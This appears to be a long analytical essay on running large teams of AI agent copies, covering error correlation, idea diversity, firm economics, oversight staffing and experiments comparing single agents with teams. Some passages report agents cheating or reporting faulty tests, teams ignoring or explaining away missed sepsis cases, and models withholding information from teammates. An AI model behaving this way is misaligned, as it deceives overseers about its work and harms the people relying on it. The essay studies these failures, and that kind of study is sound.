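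Suppose model A solves 80 of 100 problems, and its copies always solve the same 80. Model B solves only 60, but these include 10 that A can't solve. With a reliable test for correct answers, A and B together solve 90. Without one, a developer who picks an answer at random whenever the models disagree gets only 70 right, fewer than with A alone. This may be why mixed groups have done poorly at averaging and voting. On one of Kohli's datasets, the best judge was right 84.2% of the time and the panel 77.7%. On the estimation questions, no mixture of models did significantly better than copies of the most accurate one.

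### Making copies differ

Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model choose unlikely tokens more often, is the simplest remedy, but it barely helps. It changed groups' error on the estimation questions by about 1% at most, and He and colleagues found that it hardly slowed the loss of new kinds of change.

Giving copies different prompts works better for varying their ideas. In *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026) asked people and models for fitness product ideas. Giving each session the persona of a different ordinary person, such as a student who loves Zumba, made the sessions differ more from one another but made the ideas within each session more alike. Telling the model to draft short titles and revise them to be different before writing out the ideas reduced this similarity within sessions. Together, the two methods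 produced more varied ideas than people did, and the results held with GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

By contrast, *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (Ulrich, 2026) found that newer models gave more varied product ideas than older ones but still fell short of people. The difference from Deng, Brucks and Toubia's result may come from the prompts or from the measure, since they classified ideas by meaning instead of using similarity scores. Research may also be harder to vary with personas, which can steer a model toward a topic such as Zumba but can't give it the results of an experiment it has never seen.

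Giving copies different information might produce the variety that personas can't. In *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization* (2026), a model proposed one research direction for each of 24 researchers, based on their backgrounds, and produced 22 distinct ideas. This is encouraging, but the sample is small, and ideas would repeat more often among thousands of researchers.

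Letting copies discuss their answers can undo the benefit of running many of them. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) found that thirty copies working separately on hard arithmetic problems gave the equivalent of about six different answers, but after debating they gave the equivalent of only 1.8. Copies should therefore write down their own answers before they see the others'.

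Using different base models lowers the correlation between errors, but often by too little to matter. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured how often two models both accept a false claim. If their error rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂, this happens with probability

*p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))*

With one method of reading the models' judgements from their internal activity, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. If both models are wrong 20% of the time, this lowers the rate of shared errors from 9.8% to 8.2%. But if the model from the other family is wrong 25% of the time, the rate is 9.5%, which removes almost all the benefit. The measured rate fell from 9.8% to 8.9% with this method and rose from 8.4% to 8.9% with another. A more accurate checker may therefore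 be a better choice than one that differs more from the model it checks.

Running code can reveal errors that every copy missed, because whether a program crashes doesn't depend on any model's opinion. This check is weaker when copies also write the tests, because a copy that misunderstands the task may repeat the mistake in both the program and the tests.

Code also can't show whether the agent is optimizing the right score, as the Claude Opus 4.7 experiments showed. He and colleagues improved those results by rejecting proposals that resembled recent ones and favouring kinds of change the agent had neglected. The loss of variety in the agent's changes fell from 68% to 28%, and the share of gains that carried over to separate tests rose from 44% to 71%. Checking a separate test every ten rounds, and undoing changes when the gap grew too large, raised that share to 79%. Together, these measures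 slowed the work by about 1.4%.

Fine-tuning, or further training for a particular purpose, can change a model's habits more deeply. *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026) trained a small model, with 8 billion weights, to propose original research. The model's score for how evenly its ideas covered seven research approaches rose from 0.738 to 0.943 out of 1. The paper didn't test whether separately trained versions of the model would make different mistakes.

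Trammell considers the similarity of today's copies a severe limitation, and suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. He thinks training could eventually make AI teams more varied than human ones, because artificial networks are much easier to alter than brains. That is plausible, but the evidence so far covers only modest changes to existing models.

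Running different versions of a model need not cost much more than running identical copies. In Dean's example, each of the thousand chips already holds its own set of weights, so the chips could run a thousand different versions in the same memory. But the developer would have to pay to train them, and the versions could not share working memory or weight changes as easily as identical copies can.

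## How an organization of copied workers could be run

A laboratory has to decide what each copy works on and which results to trust, whether the copies are identical or slightly different. This is slow and expensive in human organizations. Economists have several theories about why, and copying workers removes some of the causes.

### What limits human firms

In 1937 the economist Ronald Coase asked why firms exist when people could buy everything they need on the market. His answer was transaction costs, the costs of making a deal beyond the price. If a laboratory pays a contractor to clean a dataset, it has to find the contractor, agree terms, protect its secrets and check the work. Giving the job to an employee avoids much of this. But AcaWiki's *The nature of the firm* gives two of Coase's reasons why firms can't grow forever: overheads rise, and overloaded managers make more mistakes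 about where to put resources.

A manager's span of control is the number of people they supervise directly. A research director who needs four hours a week to follow each project leader's work can supervise at most ten of them in a 40-hour week. Patacconi's *Coordination and delay in hierarchies* gives conditions under which managers nearer the top supervise fewer people and spend more time coordinating them. When the returns to specialization are high, urgent work tends to widen spans and flatten the hierarchy.

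The principal–agent problem arises when one person (the principal) relies on another (the agent) to act for them, and the two have different aims or information. For example, a researcher might keep a failing project going because she wants to publish a paper on it, and her director might not know enough about the project to notice.

Hierarchies also save experts' time. *Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production* (Garicano, 2000) describes firms in which ordinary workers handle common problems and pass the exceptional ones to specialists. In a laboratory, junior engineers fix most bugs and take only the strange ones to a senior engineer.

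Ide and Talamàs (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, add AI workers to this model. Let *z* be the share of problems a worker can solve alone. Each request for help takes a specialist *h* times as long as a worker spends on a problem. One specialist can then support *n* workers, where

*h × n × (1 − z) = 1*

Suppose workers solve 90% of problems and send the rest to a specialist. If each request takes the specialist a tenth as long as a problem takes a worker, one specialist can support 100 workers. If the specialist can solve 98% of all problems, the group solves 98 of every 100 it attempts. If all 101 worked separately, they would solve about 91 in the same time.

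This reason for a hierarchy disappears if the specialist is a copy of the workers, because the specialist fails at the same problems they do. The group would solve 90 problems, slightly fewer than 101 copies working separately would. Ide and Talamàs therefore conclude that a firm would never use AI at both levels. It would put either a more knowledgeable person above AI workers or an AI above less knowledgeable people.

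The conclusion depends on the assumption that all AI agents know the same things. A copy that thinks for longer, or has read the history of a project, may solve a problem that another copy could not. A hierarchy of copies can make sense if the senior copies have more compute or different information.

### Copying workers, teams and managers

Copying would let a laboratory put its best worker in every job. In his essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel imagines Google with a million AI engineers, all as good as its most celebrated programmers. He also imagines copying whole teams, so that a small group that has worked well together could take on a thousand projects at once. But a team may have succeeded partly by luck, and its copies would not necessarily be as lucky.

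Hanson expects firms of emulated workers to train one copy and then duplicate it, which spreads the cost of training over all the duplicates. He also expects these firms to want workers who vary little in productivity but trainees who vary a lot, which makes sense if a firm can discard most of its trainees. For example, a laboratory could let a hundred copies learn a codebase in different ways, test them all, and start every later worker from the working memory of the best one.

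Patel thinks copying would change management even more than ordinary work. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, can't follow what 200,000 employees are doing. Patel suggests replacing the company's 30,000 middle managers with copies of an AI version of Pichai. The copies would write every product's strategy and review every code change according to a single vision.

Each of these managers would start with everything the original knew, so nobody would have to brief them, but they would soon know different things. A thousand agents writing 62 tokens a second produce about 5.4 billion tokens a day. A manager with a working memory of a million tokens could read a 1,000-token summary from each agent, but only about a five-thousandth of the day's full output. Reading all of it would take about 5,400 copies of the manager. Each copy would know only its own part, so the copies would have to report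 to one another much as human managers do.

Running one manager faster avoids some of this. Hanson expects managers of emulated workers to run fast and to supervise more subordinates than human managers do. But at OpenAI's prices from March 2027, fourteen standard copies would do as much managing as one Ultrafast copy for a sixth of the price. The faster manager is probably not worth the extra money for routine approvals. It may be for setting priorities, where it helps if one mind has considered all the options.

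A laboratory could also copy a worker for a single task. In Hanson's scenario, short-lived copies called "spurs" do most of the work. They start with the original's memories and end or retire when the task is done, often after what feels to them like an hour. Spurs cut costs by a factor of two or three, but the original misses what it would have learned by doing the task. Language models already work in short sessions, and developers can use them in much the same way. For example, to keep its own working memory free for the project, an agent could have a temporary copy read fifty papers and return one paragraph.

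Hanson suggests that temporary copies could also judge secret information. Suppose a team can't show a customer's data to the laboratory's safety reviewer. The team could show the data to a copy of the reviewer in a sealed system that lets out only a yes or a no. The reviewer would learn what it would have decided without seeing the data.

When a human researcher leaves, the laboratory loses any knowledge she has not written down or taught to others. A laboratory can save a copy's working memory and restart the copy months later, though the copy would have to catch up on everything that had changed in the meantime. Hanson expects emulated workers to save themselves at least every five minutes of their own time. For language models, restarting from saved memory works best while the weights stay the same, because a newer model would have to reread the text.

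### One training cost for many copies

A developer can afford to spend far more on training one model than anyone could spend on training one person. If extra training in chip design costs $10 million, that is $10,000 per copy for a thousand copies and $10 per copy for a million. Epoch AI argues that this gives AI increasing returns to scale, meaning that doubling the compute more than doubles the output.

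The argument makes two assumptions. Let *T* be the compute used to train the model and *I* the compute used to run it. Doubling *I* doubles output, because twice as many copies do twice as much work. The developer can also cut *T* by a factor of *x* and keep output the same by raising *I* by a factor of *x^c*. For example, a less thoroughly trained model might match a better one by making more attempts at each task. Together these assumptions imply

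*output = constant × I × T^c*

Epoch AI's earlier work suggests that *c* is about 1, with substantial uncertainty. If *c* is exactly 1, doubling both kinds of compute quadruples output, because there are twice as many copies and each does twice as much work with the same running compute.

Epoch AI expects this to hold only for a limited number of doublings. Developers can usually trade training compute for running compute over a few orders of magnitude at most, and eventually more training stops improving performance on a given task. The formula measures the quantity of output, so it leaves out any fall in price when AI workers produce much more of something.

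For research, the assumption that twice as many copies do twice as much is doubtful. If the parallelization exponent is λ, and a more efficient copy counts as several ordinary ones, doubling all the compute multiplies effective effort by

*2^(λ × (1 + c))*

When *c* is 1 and λ is 0.5, doubling the compute exactly doubles the effort. If λ is lower, the losses from crowding outweigh the gain from spreading the training compute over more copies.

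### Conflicts of interest among copies

Patel predicts in his Dwarkesh Podcast essay that a firm made of copies would have no principal–agent problem among its workers. Chatterji, Rock and Talamàs suggest more cautiously in *Transformative AI and Firms* that AI could reduce the risk of opportunism, so economists would have to revise theories that explain firms as a way to control it. Copies lack some of the usual motives for opportunism because they have no careers to advance, no families to support and no salaries at stake in arguments about priorities.

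But shared weights make copies respond alike only when their situations are alike. If one copy is told to cut the cost of a training run and another is told to make the model as accurate as possible, they will disagree about how many experiments to run. Training can create conflicts too. If a developer rewards each team for its own test scores, the model may learn to protect those scores even when that harms other teams.

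Copies also have different information. A manager with the same weights as a worker still doesn't know whether the worker ran the test it reports. In Vaid's experiments, copies of the same model cheated or reported a faulty test depending on what they had just read. A laboratory therefore still has to check the work, and the checker may excuse the same shortcuts as the worker.

Hanson expects copies of the same person to favour their own "clan", which would be a worse problem than family favouritism is today. Firms would need strong rules against it and would rely less on expert opinion, since experts might be protecting a member of their own clan. Language models might not develop such loyalties, but a laboratory that has copies of a model review each other's work should test for them.

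Patel expects one conflict, between managers and shareholders, to get worse, because AI managers would know everything about the firm while shareholders would know no more than they do now. People in charge of an AI laboratory would be in a similar position to the shareholders.

Even copies that agreed about everything would need a way to set priorities. Patel argues that a firm's internal plans need an outside test, which profits and losses provide in a market. For an AI laboratory, the test might be how well its next model performs. That result could take months, and until then the copies might be improving scores that turn out not to matter.

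### Central plans and local knowledge

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that no central planner could run an economy well, because much of the necessary knowledge is local, temporary or hard to put into words. Much of the knowledge needed to run a laboratory is like this too. An agent watching a training run might notice that errors rise whenever another team uses the same storage system. A central scheduler can avoid the clash only if this information reaches it in time.

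Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, reply that AI weakens Hayek's argument by turning more local knowledge into data that can move to the centre and by letting the centre process more of that data. Companies began doing this long before modern AI. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies used software at its headquarters to tell each shop when to mix dough and which varieties to bake.

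Their model compares central ownership with ownership by local managers. Suppose a laboratory has *N* projects and the centre can process information about *K* of them. Let *m* be the factor by which central coordination raises the return on a manager's effort, and *a* the share of the ordinary return that the manager could get without the centre. Central ownership is certain to create more value if

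*m > (N ÷ K) × (1 + a × (N + 1) ÷ (N − 1))*

With 100 projects and *a* at 0.2, coordination must multiply returns by about 12 if the centre can follow only ten projects, but by only 1.2 if it can follow all 100. Central ownership may still be better when coordination helps less than this.

In the model, local ownership helps because managers put more effort into what they own. AI copies presumably work equally hard whoever owns the project, so that advantage may not apply. Knowledge still has to reach the centre, and every additional copy produces more of it to send. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect much more centralization overall, but they acknowledge that AI does worse in rare situations with little data, and that local decisions are better when communication is too slow. Research produces many rare situations, so project teams probably need some freedom to act on what they find.

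### When nobody is responsible for the whole

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested five Claude models to see what happens when several copies share a job that one could do alone. In each team, a manager divided the work among eight coders running the same model. The coders could not message one another.

One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000, and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, and treating the 27 needed to reach the target would raise the average cost across all 100 to at least $1,445. The agents therefore had to choose between safety and cost. In a second task, they had to build a news recommender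 that would attract many views but show little misinformation, and again they could not meet both goals.

Teams usually gave up more safety than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model, the team's program had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 but 1 to 5 points for the two weaker models. On the news task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, so a model's ability did not predict how well its copies would work as a team.

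The table shows how much each arrangement improved the safety score over an ordinary team, averaged across the models.

| Arrangement | Sepsis, percentage points | News, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| A single agent | 24.1 | 12.4 |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Team with a written safety specification | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Team with both a lead and a specification | 31.8 | 8.5 |

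Group chat did not reliably improve results. On the sepsis task, it raised Mythos Preview's score by 54 points but lowered Opus 4.6's by 3. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help either, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems in the whole system.

One of the eight coders served as safety lead, who was responsible for the finished system and could change any file. Having a safety lead helped greatly on the sepsis task but had no clear effect on the news task. The most reliable arrangement combined the lead with a specification that the manager wrote before dividing up the work.

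Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem for someone else. They had another model read the agents' transcripts and found that teams were less likely than single agents to test the complete program or notice that it was missing sepsis cases. When teams did notice, they more often ignored the problem, explained it away or left it to another agent. Staying within an assigned task is usually good behaviour, but here it meant that no agent took responsibility for the whole program.

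Differences in testing, noticing and fixing statistically accounted for 84% of the sepsis gap but only 16% of the news gap. The study assigned team structures at random, but not these behaviours, so it can't prove that the behaviours caused either gap. The score measures which of two conflicting goals the agents favoured, not the overall quality of their work. Someone with authority over costs might have moved the teams toward the other goal.

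In Ide and Talamàs's model, a senior copy adds nothing because it knows no more than the others, but the sepsis result suggests that it can add a lot if its job is to check something the others would not.

### A laboratory of a thousand agents

Here is one way to organize a thousand copies, with three people in charge. The numbers are invented.

| Role | Agents | Work |
|---|---|---|
| Director | 1 | Sets priorities and writes the overall specification |
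| Programme managers | 10 | Each supervises ten teams |
| Team managers | 100 | Each divides one project among seven or eight workers |
| Workers | 762 | Write code, run experiments and analyse results |
| Reviewers | 127 | Check results before other teams use them |

One worker in each team is also responsible for testing the team's combined result. If each worker finishes four pieces of work a day, the laboratory produces 3,048 pieces a day. A reviewer that spends an hour on each piece can check 24 a day, so 127 reviewers are just enough. With 50 reviewers, 1,848 pieces a day would go unchecked or join a queue, and adding workers without adding reviewers would lengthen the queue. An hour is too short if checking a piece of work means repeating a three-day experiment.

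The three people are a tighter limit. Suppose reviewers pass them the most important or doubtful 5% of results, about 152 a day, and each takes half an hour to decide. That is 76 hours of work a day, but the three people have only 24 working hours between them, enough for 48 cases. At this rate one person can support 80 workers, so the three can keep up with 240 of the 762.

If reviewers passed only 1% of results to the people, the people could handle those cases in about 15 hours, but the reviewers would have to settle more themselves. If a tenth of all results were wrong and the reviewers caught 80% of those, about 61 wrong results would still get through every day. A second, fully independent check of the same quality would reduce that to 12, but another copy of the same reviewer would miss many of the same mistakes. The people could use their remaining nine hours to check 18 accepted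 results at random, and would find a mistake about every two or three days.

Running all the agents ten times as fast would not overload the AI reviewers, as long as their checks didn't have to wait for experiments. But each worker would send people ten times as many cases, and at the original 5%, one person could support only eight workers.

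## Experiments that vary the number of cooperating agents

The thousand-agent laboratory assumes that each worker does as much work in a team as it would alone. Since 2025, researchers have tested this assumption with real agents, mostly in teams of two to a few dozen. Some teams did far better than one agent and others far worse, partly because the tests compared different things.

### What a fair test holds fixed

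To measure the effect of teamwork, an experiment has to give one agent and a team the same model, tools and instructions. It also has to give them either equal tokens or equal time, since it can't do both if every agent writes continuously at the same speed. At 60 tokens a second each, one agent produces about 2.2 million tokens in ten hours, and ten agents produce as many in one hour. Comparing them with equal tokens shows whether teamwork saves or wastes computation, while comparing them with equal time shows what a company gains by paying for ten times as many tokens.

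A team can outperform a single agent in output, speed or ability. Suppose one agent needs ten hours to write a program. Ten agents working separately can write ten programs in that time, but no single program is ready sooner. If they instead work together on one program and finish it in two hours, they are five times as fast as one agent but use twice as many tokens. They have shown greater ability only if they finish a program that one agent would have failed to write however long it ran.

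A good test also includes agents that work separately on the same task and submit the best of their answers. The best of ten attempts is often better than a single attempt, so a team may outperform a single agent even if cooperation doesn't help.

### One agent and a team with the same budget

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) ran one of the largest controlled comparisons in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They tested 260 configurations of models, tasks and team structures on six benchmarks, keeping the tools, prompts and compute the same. In independent teams, agents worked alone and the system combined their results. A coordinator ran centralized teams, while agents in decentralized teams messaged one another. Hybrid teams had a coordinator and also let agents message one another.

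The results ranged from 80.8% better than a single agent to 70% worse. The best result came from centralized teams doing financial analysis, which splits easily into separate questions. Decentralized teams gained 9.2% on web browsing. On a planning task in which each step constrains the next, every kind of team did 39 to 70% worse than a single agent. These are relative changes, so if a single agent solved 30% of the tasks, the best team would solve 54% and the worst 9%.

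When the total token budget is fixed, the tokens agents use for messages leave fewer for the task. Each agent also sees only part of the work and has to rely on summaries of the rest. This matters little when the parts are separate, but in planning an agent may need details that the summary left out. Teams also did relatively badly on tasks that required many different tools, which Kim and colleagues attribute to the smaller token budget for each agent.

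Teams helped less when a single agent was already good at the task. Above a success rate of about 45%, adding agents tended to make results worse. Gains shrink partly because there is less room to improve: an agent that succeeds 60% of the time can't raise its success rate by more than 67%. This limit doesn't explain the losses, which probably come from the extra work of coordination. The threshold is only a rough guide, because the statistical model behind it explained just over a third of the variation in performance on data it had not been fitted to. The model was much better at choosing the best arrangement of agents, and did so correctly for 87% of the configurations in that data.

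Research problems that a single agent rarely solves are well below that threshold, so a team could help with them. But many of these problems resemble the planning task more than the financial one.

The study also reports how much errors multiplied in the traces, the step-by-step records of what the agents did. The factor was 17.2 for independent agents and 4.4 for centralized teams, whose coordinators could catch mistakes before combining the work. These factors can't be ratios of failed tasks, because 17.2 times as many failures would be possible only if a single agent failed less than 6% of the time. Errors in the trace also don't always ruin the result, since centralized teams achieved the largest gain despite their factor of 4.4. The most useful comparison is between the two kinds of team, because errors multiplied only about a quarter as much in the one with a central check.

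### Agents that have to fit their work together

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested pairs of agents on 652 programming tasks. Each agent had to add a different feature to the same program and couldn't see its partner's instructions. The features were compatible, but in 77% of the tasks the reference solutions changed the same code in conflicting ways. The agents worked on separate machines and could message each other at any time. A pair succeeded if its merged code passed the tests for both features.

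Pairs of agents running GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 25% of the time, about half as often as one agent writing both features. The pairs did worse even though they had more actions in total, since each agent could take up to 100. Their messages were often vague, late or wrong, and agents broke promises about what they would change. Messaging greatly reduced the number of conflicting edits but did not make pairs more likely to succeed.

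Khatua and colleagues also tested larger teams on a smaller set of 46 tasks. Success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Part of this fall would be expected if each extra agent adds another feature that has to work. If each feature passed independently 83% of the time, all of them would pass 69% of the time with two agents, 57% with three and 47% with four. The measured rates fell faster, which suggests that agents in larger teams also interfered with each other more. With so few tasks, though, each rate could be off by more than ten percentage points.

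CooperBench is deliberately difficult for teams. A sensible manager would give two overlapping features to one agent, or let the second agent start from the first one's finished code. The results therefore show how badly those models handled overlapping work, but they don't measure how much a laboratory would lose if it divided its projects well.

Agents can also fail to help each other when they lose nothing by helping. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, put ten copies of a model in a game with 100 pieces of information. Each agent always had two tasks, and each task required four pieces, most of which other agents held. Sending a piece carried no penalty, the sender kept it, and every agent had instructions to maximize the group's revenue. OpenAI's o3 completed 17% as many tasks as it would have with perfect cooperation, while the weaker o3-mini managed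 50%. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with 79%. Across eight models, general ability had almost no correlation with performance, though the sample is too small to rule out a link.

To find the cause, Yadav and colleagues automated one half of the exchange at a time:

| Model | Normal game | Requests sent automatically | Requests answered automatically |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
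| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |

When the system answered every request, o3 did almost perfectly, so it understood the game. When the system sent the requests and o3 only had to answer them, the group still did badly, which the researchers interpret as withholding. This interpretation is weaker for o3-mini, which answered 95% of requests in the normal game but scored two thirds lower when the system sent them. It may instead have struggled with the large number of automatic requests.

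A small reward for sharing helped the models that withheld information, and explicit instructions roughly doubled the scores of those that had trouble playing. Developers can easily add both, so this kind of failure may not last.

Recognizing which information matters is harder. In one test in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts that all four knew favoured the wrong option, while facts that only one agent knew favoured the right one. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Groups running Mythos 5 chose correctly in about 85% of cases, and groups running the other models in only 17 to 36%. Research teams face the same problem whenever one agent has seen a result that contradicts what the others believe.

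### What additional agents cost

In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) had teams of 1 to 32 agents build eight web applications, such as a shop and a library system, keeping the model and set of roles the same. Tokens per agent fell as teams grew to around eight agents, then rose.

Wu and colleagues call the team size with the fewest tokens per agent optimal, but this measure doesn't show that eight agents are better than one. If one agent uses 100,000 tokens to build an application and eight agents use 50,000 each, tokens per agent halve but the total quadruples. In the experiment, total tokens rose with every increase in team size, so one agent always used the fewest. The experiment didn't measure whether larger teams built better applications or finished sooner, either of which might have justified the extra tokens.

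Beyond a certain team size, tokens per agent start to rise, so doubling the team more than doubles the total for the same application. Some of that increase must be extra work that the team itself creates. A more structured arrangement, with specialists who communicate mainly through a coordinator, used about as many tokens as existing systems and produced work of similar quality, but it took longer, so it would not suit a company that uses many agents to save time.

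### A search for software flaws

Searching for security flaws suits a team because agents can search different files at once, and if one agent misses a flaw, the others' work isn't affected. Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to look for flaws in 15 open-source projects. The agents reviewed each other's findings, and a separate agent decided which were valid and new. For comparison, Anthropic also had independent agents search different sections of the code. Both groups used Claude Mythos Preview.

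| | Independent agents | Coordinating agents |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws found | 21 | 266 |
| Tokens used | 6.5 million | 27 million |
| Flaws per million tokens | 3.2 | 9.9 |
| The same, counting only flaws in the core code | 3.2 | about 4.9 |

The coordinating agents found nearly 13 times as many flaws as the independent agents but used about four times as many tokens, so they found about three times as many flaws per token. The independent agents had been told to look in the core code, and about half of the flaws the coordinating agents found were outside it. Leaving those out reduces the advantage per token to about 1.5-fold, which Anthropic describes as comparable efficiency. This adjustment somewhat understates the coordinating agents' efficiency, because it still counts the tokens they spent searching outside the core code.

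A fairer test would have given the independent agents 27 million tokens and let them search anywhere. Without that test, no one can say how much of the gain came from cooperation and how much from freedom to choose where to look. Cooperation probably helped, because the cooperating agents built tools and specialized in particular kinds of flaw. They also kept finding flaws at a roughly constant rate, so they had not run out of easy targets when the search ended.

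The two groups found only 12 of the same flaws, so the independent agents found nine that the much larger search missed. A company that wants to find every flaw has reason to run both kinds of search. The model also mattered a great deal, since coordinating agents running Opus 4.8 found only 41 flaws.

### Building one piece of software together

Anthropic also gave teams of 10 to 80 agents 12 hours to build an online fantasy game, a task whose parts had to fit together. Agents submitted changes as pull requests, which become part of the shared program only when someone merges them. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the proportion merged fell steeply as teams grew. Eighty copies of Opus 4.6 opened 980 pull requests, most of which were never merged.

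Newer models merged most of their changes. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents did so largely by avoiding each other's files, while Sonnet 5 agents shared files and still merged their work. Assigning roles or appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference. All the teams made bad games, with confusing interfaces and a pace too fast for people. Better coordination didn't improve the agents' judgement about what makes a game enjoyable.

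The coding company Cursor had more success after redesigning its system. Its earlier swarm, the company's term for a large team of agents, had built a web browser that worked but fell far short of polished software. In *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, Lin describes a test in which Cursor gave the old and new swarms the same models and the same four hours to rebuild SQLite, a widely used database program, from its 835-page manual. Neither swarm had access to the internet, the original code or the tests Cursor later used for grading.

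After four hours, the new swarm's databases passed 73 to 85% of the tests, depending on the models, compared with 11 to 77% for the old swarm's. Every version from the new swarm eventually passed all of them. The difference was clearest with Grok 4.5:

| | Old swarm | New swarm |
|---|---|---|
| Running time | under 2 hours, when Cursor stopped it | 4 hours |
| Conflicting edits | more than 70,000 | fewer than 1,000 |
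| Conflicts in the worst file | 7,771 | 47 |
| Separate software packages | 54 | 9 |

The old swarm recorded changes about 70 times as fast as the new one, but many of those changes undid or duplicated other agents' work. The old swarm built three separate packages for handling database queries. In the new swarm, planning agents divide up the job, make the design decisions and record them in shared documents. Worker agents carry out those decisions, a neutral agent settles conflicting edits, and several kinds of reviewer check the code.

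This experiment compares two ways of organizing agents, not different numbers of them. Cursor changed many things at once, so we can't tell from the results which change helped most. The company also ran single agents but graded them only informally, so it is unclear whether a swarm was necessary. SQLite's code is public, so the models had probably seen it in training. Rebuilding a familiar program is easier to plan than research with an unknown outcome.

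Lin suspects that the swarm works mainly because each agent can keep its working memory free for one part of the job, and that running in parallel matters less. If so, a single agent that used temporary copies one after another might do nearly as well, but more slowly.

The results also suggest that most workers don't need to be the best model. Using GPT-5.5 for every role cost $10,565, including $9,373 for the workers. Using Opus 4.8 as planner and the cheaper Composer 2.5 as worker gave similar quality for $1,339, including $411 for the workers. A developer could therefore reserve its strongest model for planning and still run a large workforce, at least when a detailed plan is possible.

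### Varying agent numbers on an AI research problem

There is hardly any evidence from live tests that hold an AI research problem fixed and vary the number of agents. The test in which small teams with shared notes beat both short and long solo attempts at a machine-learning task comes close, but it included no larger teams. *Predictable Swarm Scaling* (Chai, 2026) simulates agents searching for a better recipe for training a model. Each step is a variation on an earlier recipe, and an agent can start it only after finishing the steps it builds on.

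Chai fitted the pattern of steps to two real searches by AI systems, one for training language models and one for training image generators. The language-model search had about 723 steps in 17 layers, with each step building on one in the layer above. In the simulation, steps take longer as the search goes deeper, from 1 unit of time at the start to 10 in the last layer.

Those numbers set a limit on how much extra agents can help. With the typical layer sizes in the simulation, one agent would need about 3,000 units of time to finish every step. The longest chain has 17 steps and takes

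*1 + 1.56 + 2.13 + … + 10 ≈ 94 units*

Even with unlimited agents and perfect coordination, the search would therefore be only a little over 30 times as fast. A thousand agents would be no faster than a few hundred, because no layer has enough steps to occupy them all.

The agents could not save much time by stopping early either, because the best recipe in the real language-model search was 94% of the way down. A laboratory could run several such searches at once, which would improve its chance of finding an unusually good recipe. Chai allows for this by giving separate searches of the same problem different prospects.

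The simulation gives each step a fixed place in the order, but a very good researcher might skip steps by guessing which combination of changes would work. The simulated agents also don't compete for chips, as real ones might. In one of Anthropic's experiments, agents that shared a limited system sent it 2.4 million job requests, of which it accepted 117.

### Whether more agents add speed or intelligence

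The futurist and author Naam (2026) argues in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that parallel agents mostly add speed. They can solve many problems sooner, but their advantage on harder problems shrinks quickly as their number grows and may disappear. Naam therefore doubts that even billions of copies of today's models would make repeated breakthroughs on the hardest problems. He compares measured gains from up to about 100 agents with the gains assumed in models of an intelligence explosion, in which AI research speeds itself up dramatically. When extended to a billion agents, the assumed gains are orders of magnitude larger than the measured ones.

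The tests of teams mostly support the claim about harder problems, at least for the models they used. But the extension to a billion agents depends heavily on the shape of the curve. Suppose going from one agent to ten produces one unit of improvement. Here is what three simple patterns would then predict:

| Pattern | 10 agents | 100 agents | 1 billion agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each tenfold increase adds half as much as the last | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
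| Each tenfold increase adds the same amount | 1 | 2 | 9 |
| Effective effort grows with λ = 0.5 | 1 | 4.2 | about 14,600 |

The highest prediction is less than three times the lowest at 100 agents and more than 7,000 times the lowest at a billion. Experiments with up to 100 agents can make some patterns look unlikely, but they can't establish that a pattern continues for seven more tenfold increases. New problems and new ways of organizing agents could appear in very large groups.

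A benchmark score can't exceed 100%, so it has to flatten eventually, even if the underlying effort keeps growing. Models of an intelligence explosion use effective effort, which has no such limit, so a flattening score is weak evidence against those models unless the benchmark still has many unsolved problems.

In a rival analysis quoted in *Import AI 475* (Clark, 2026), the philosopher Toby Ord measures teams in tokens instead. Four agents needed about twice as many tokens in total as one agent to reach the same performance. Each used about half as many as the single agent, so the team could finish in about half the time. In general, using ten times as many agents improved performance as much as giving one agent three to five times as many tokens. That corresponds to a λ of 0.48 to 0.70, within the range of estimates for human research. Ord had hoped for a lower value, which would have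 made an intelligence explosion less likely.

If that rate held indefinitely, using a million agents would be equivalent to giving one agent between 729 and about 16,000 times as many tokens. For a billion agents, the multiple would be between 20,000 and 2 million. Because a small difference at ten agents grows to a hundredfold difference at a billion, extrapolating from Ord's estimate is no safer than extrapolating from Naam's.

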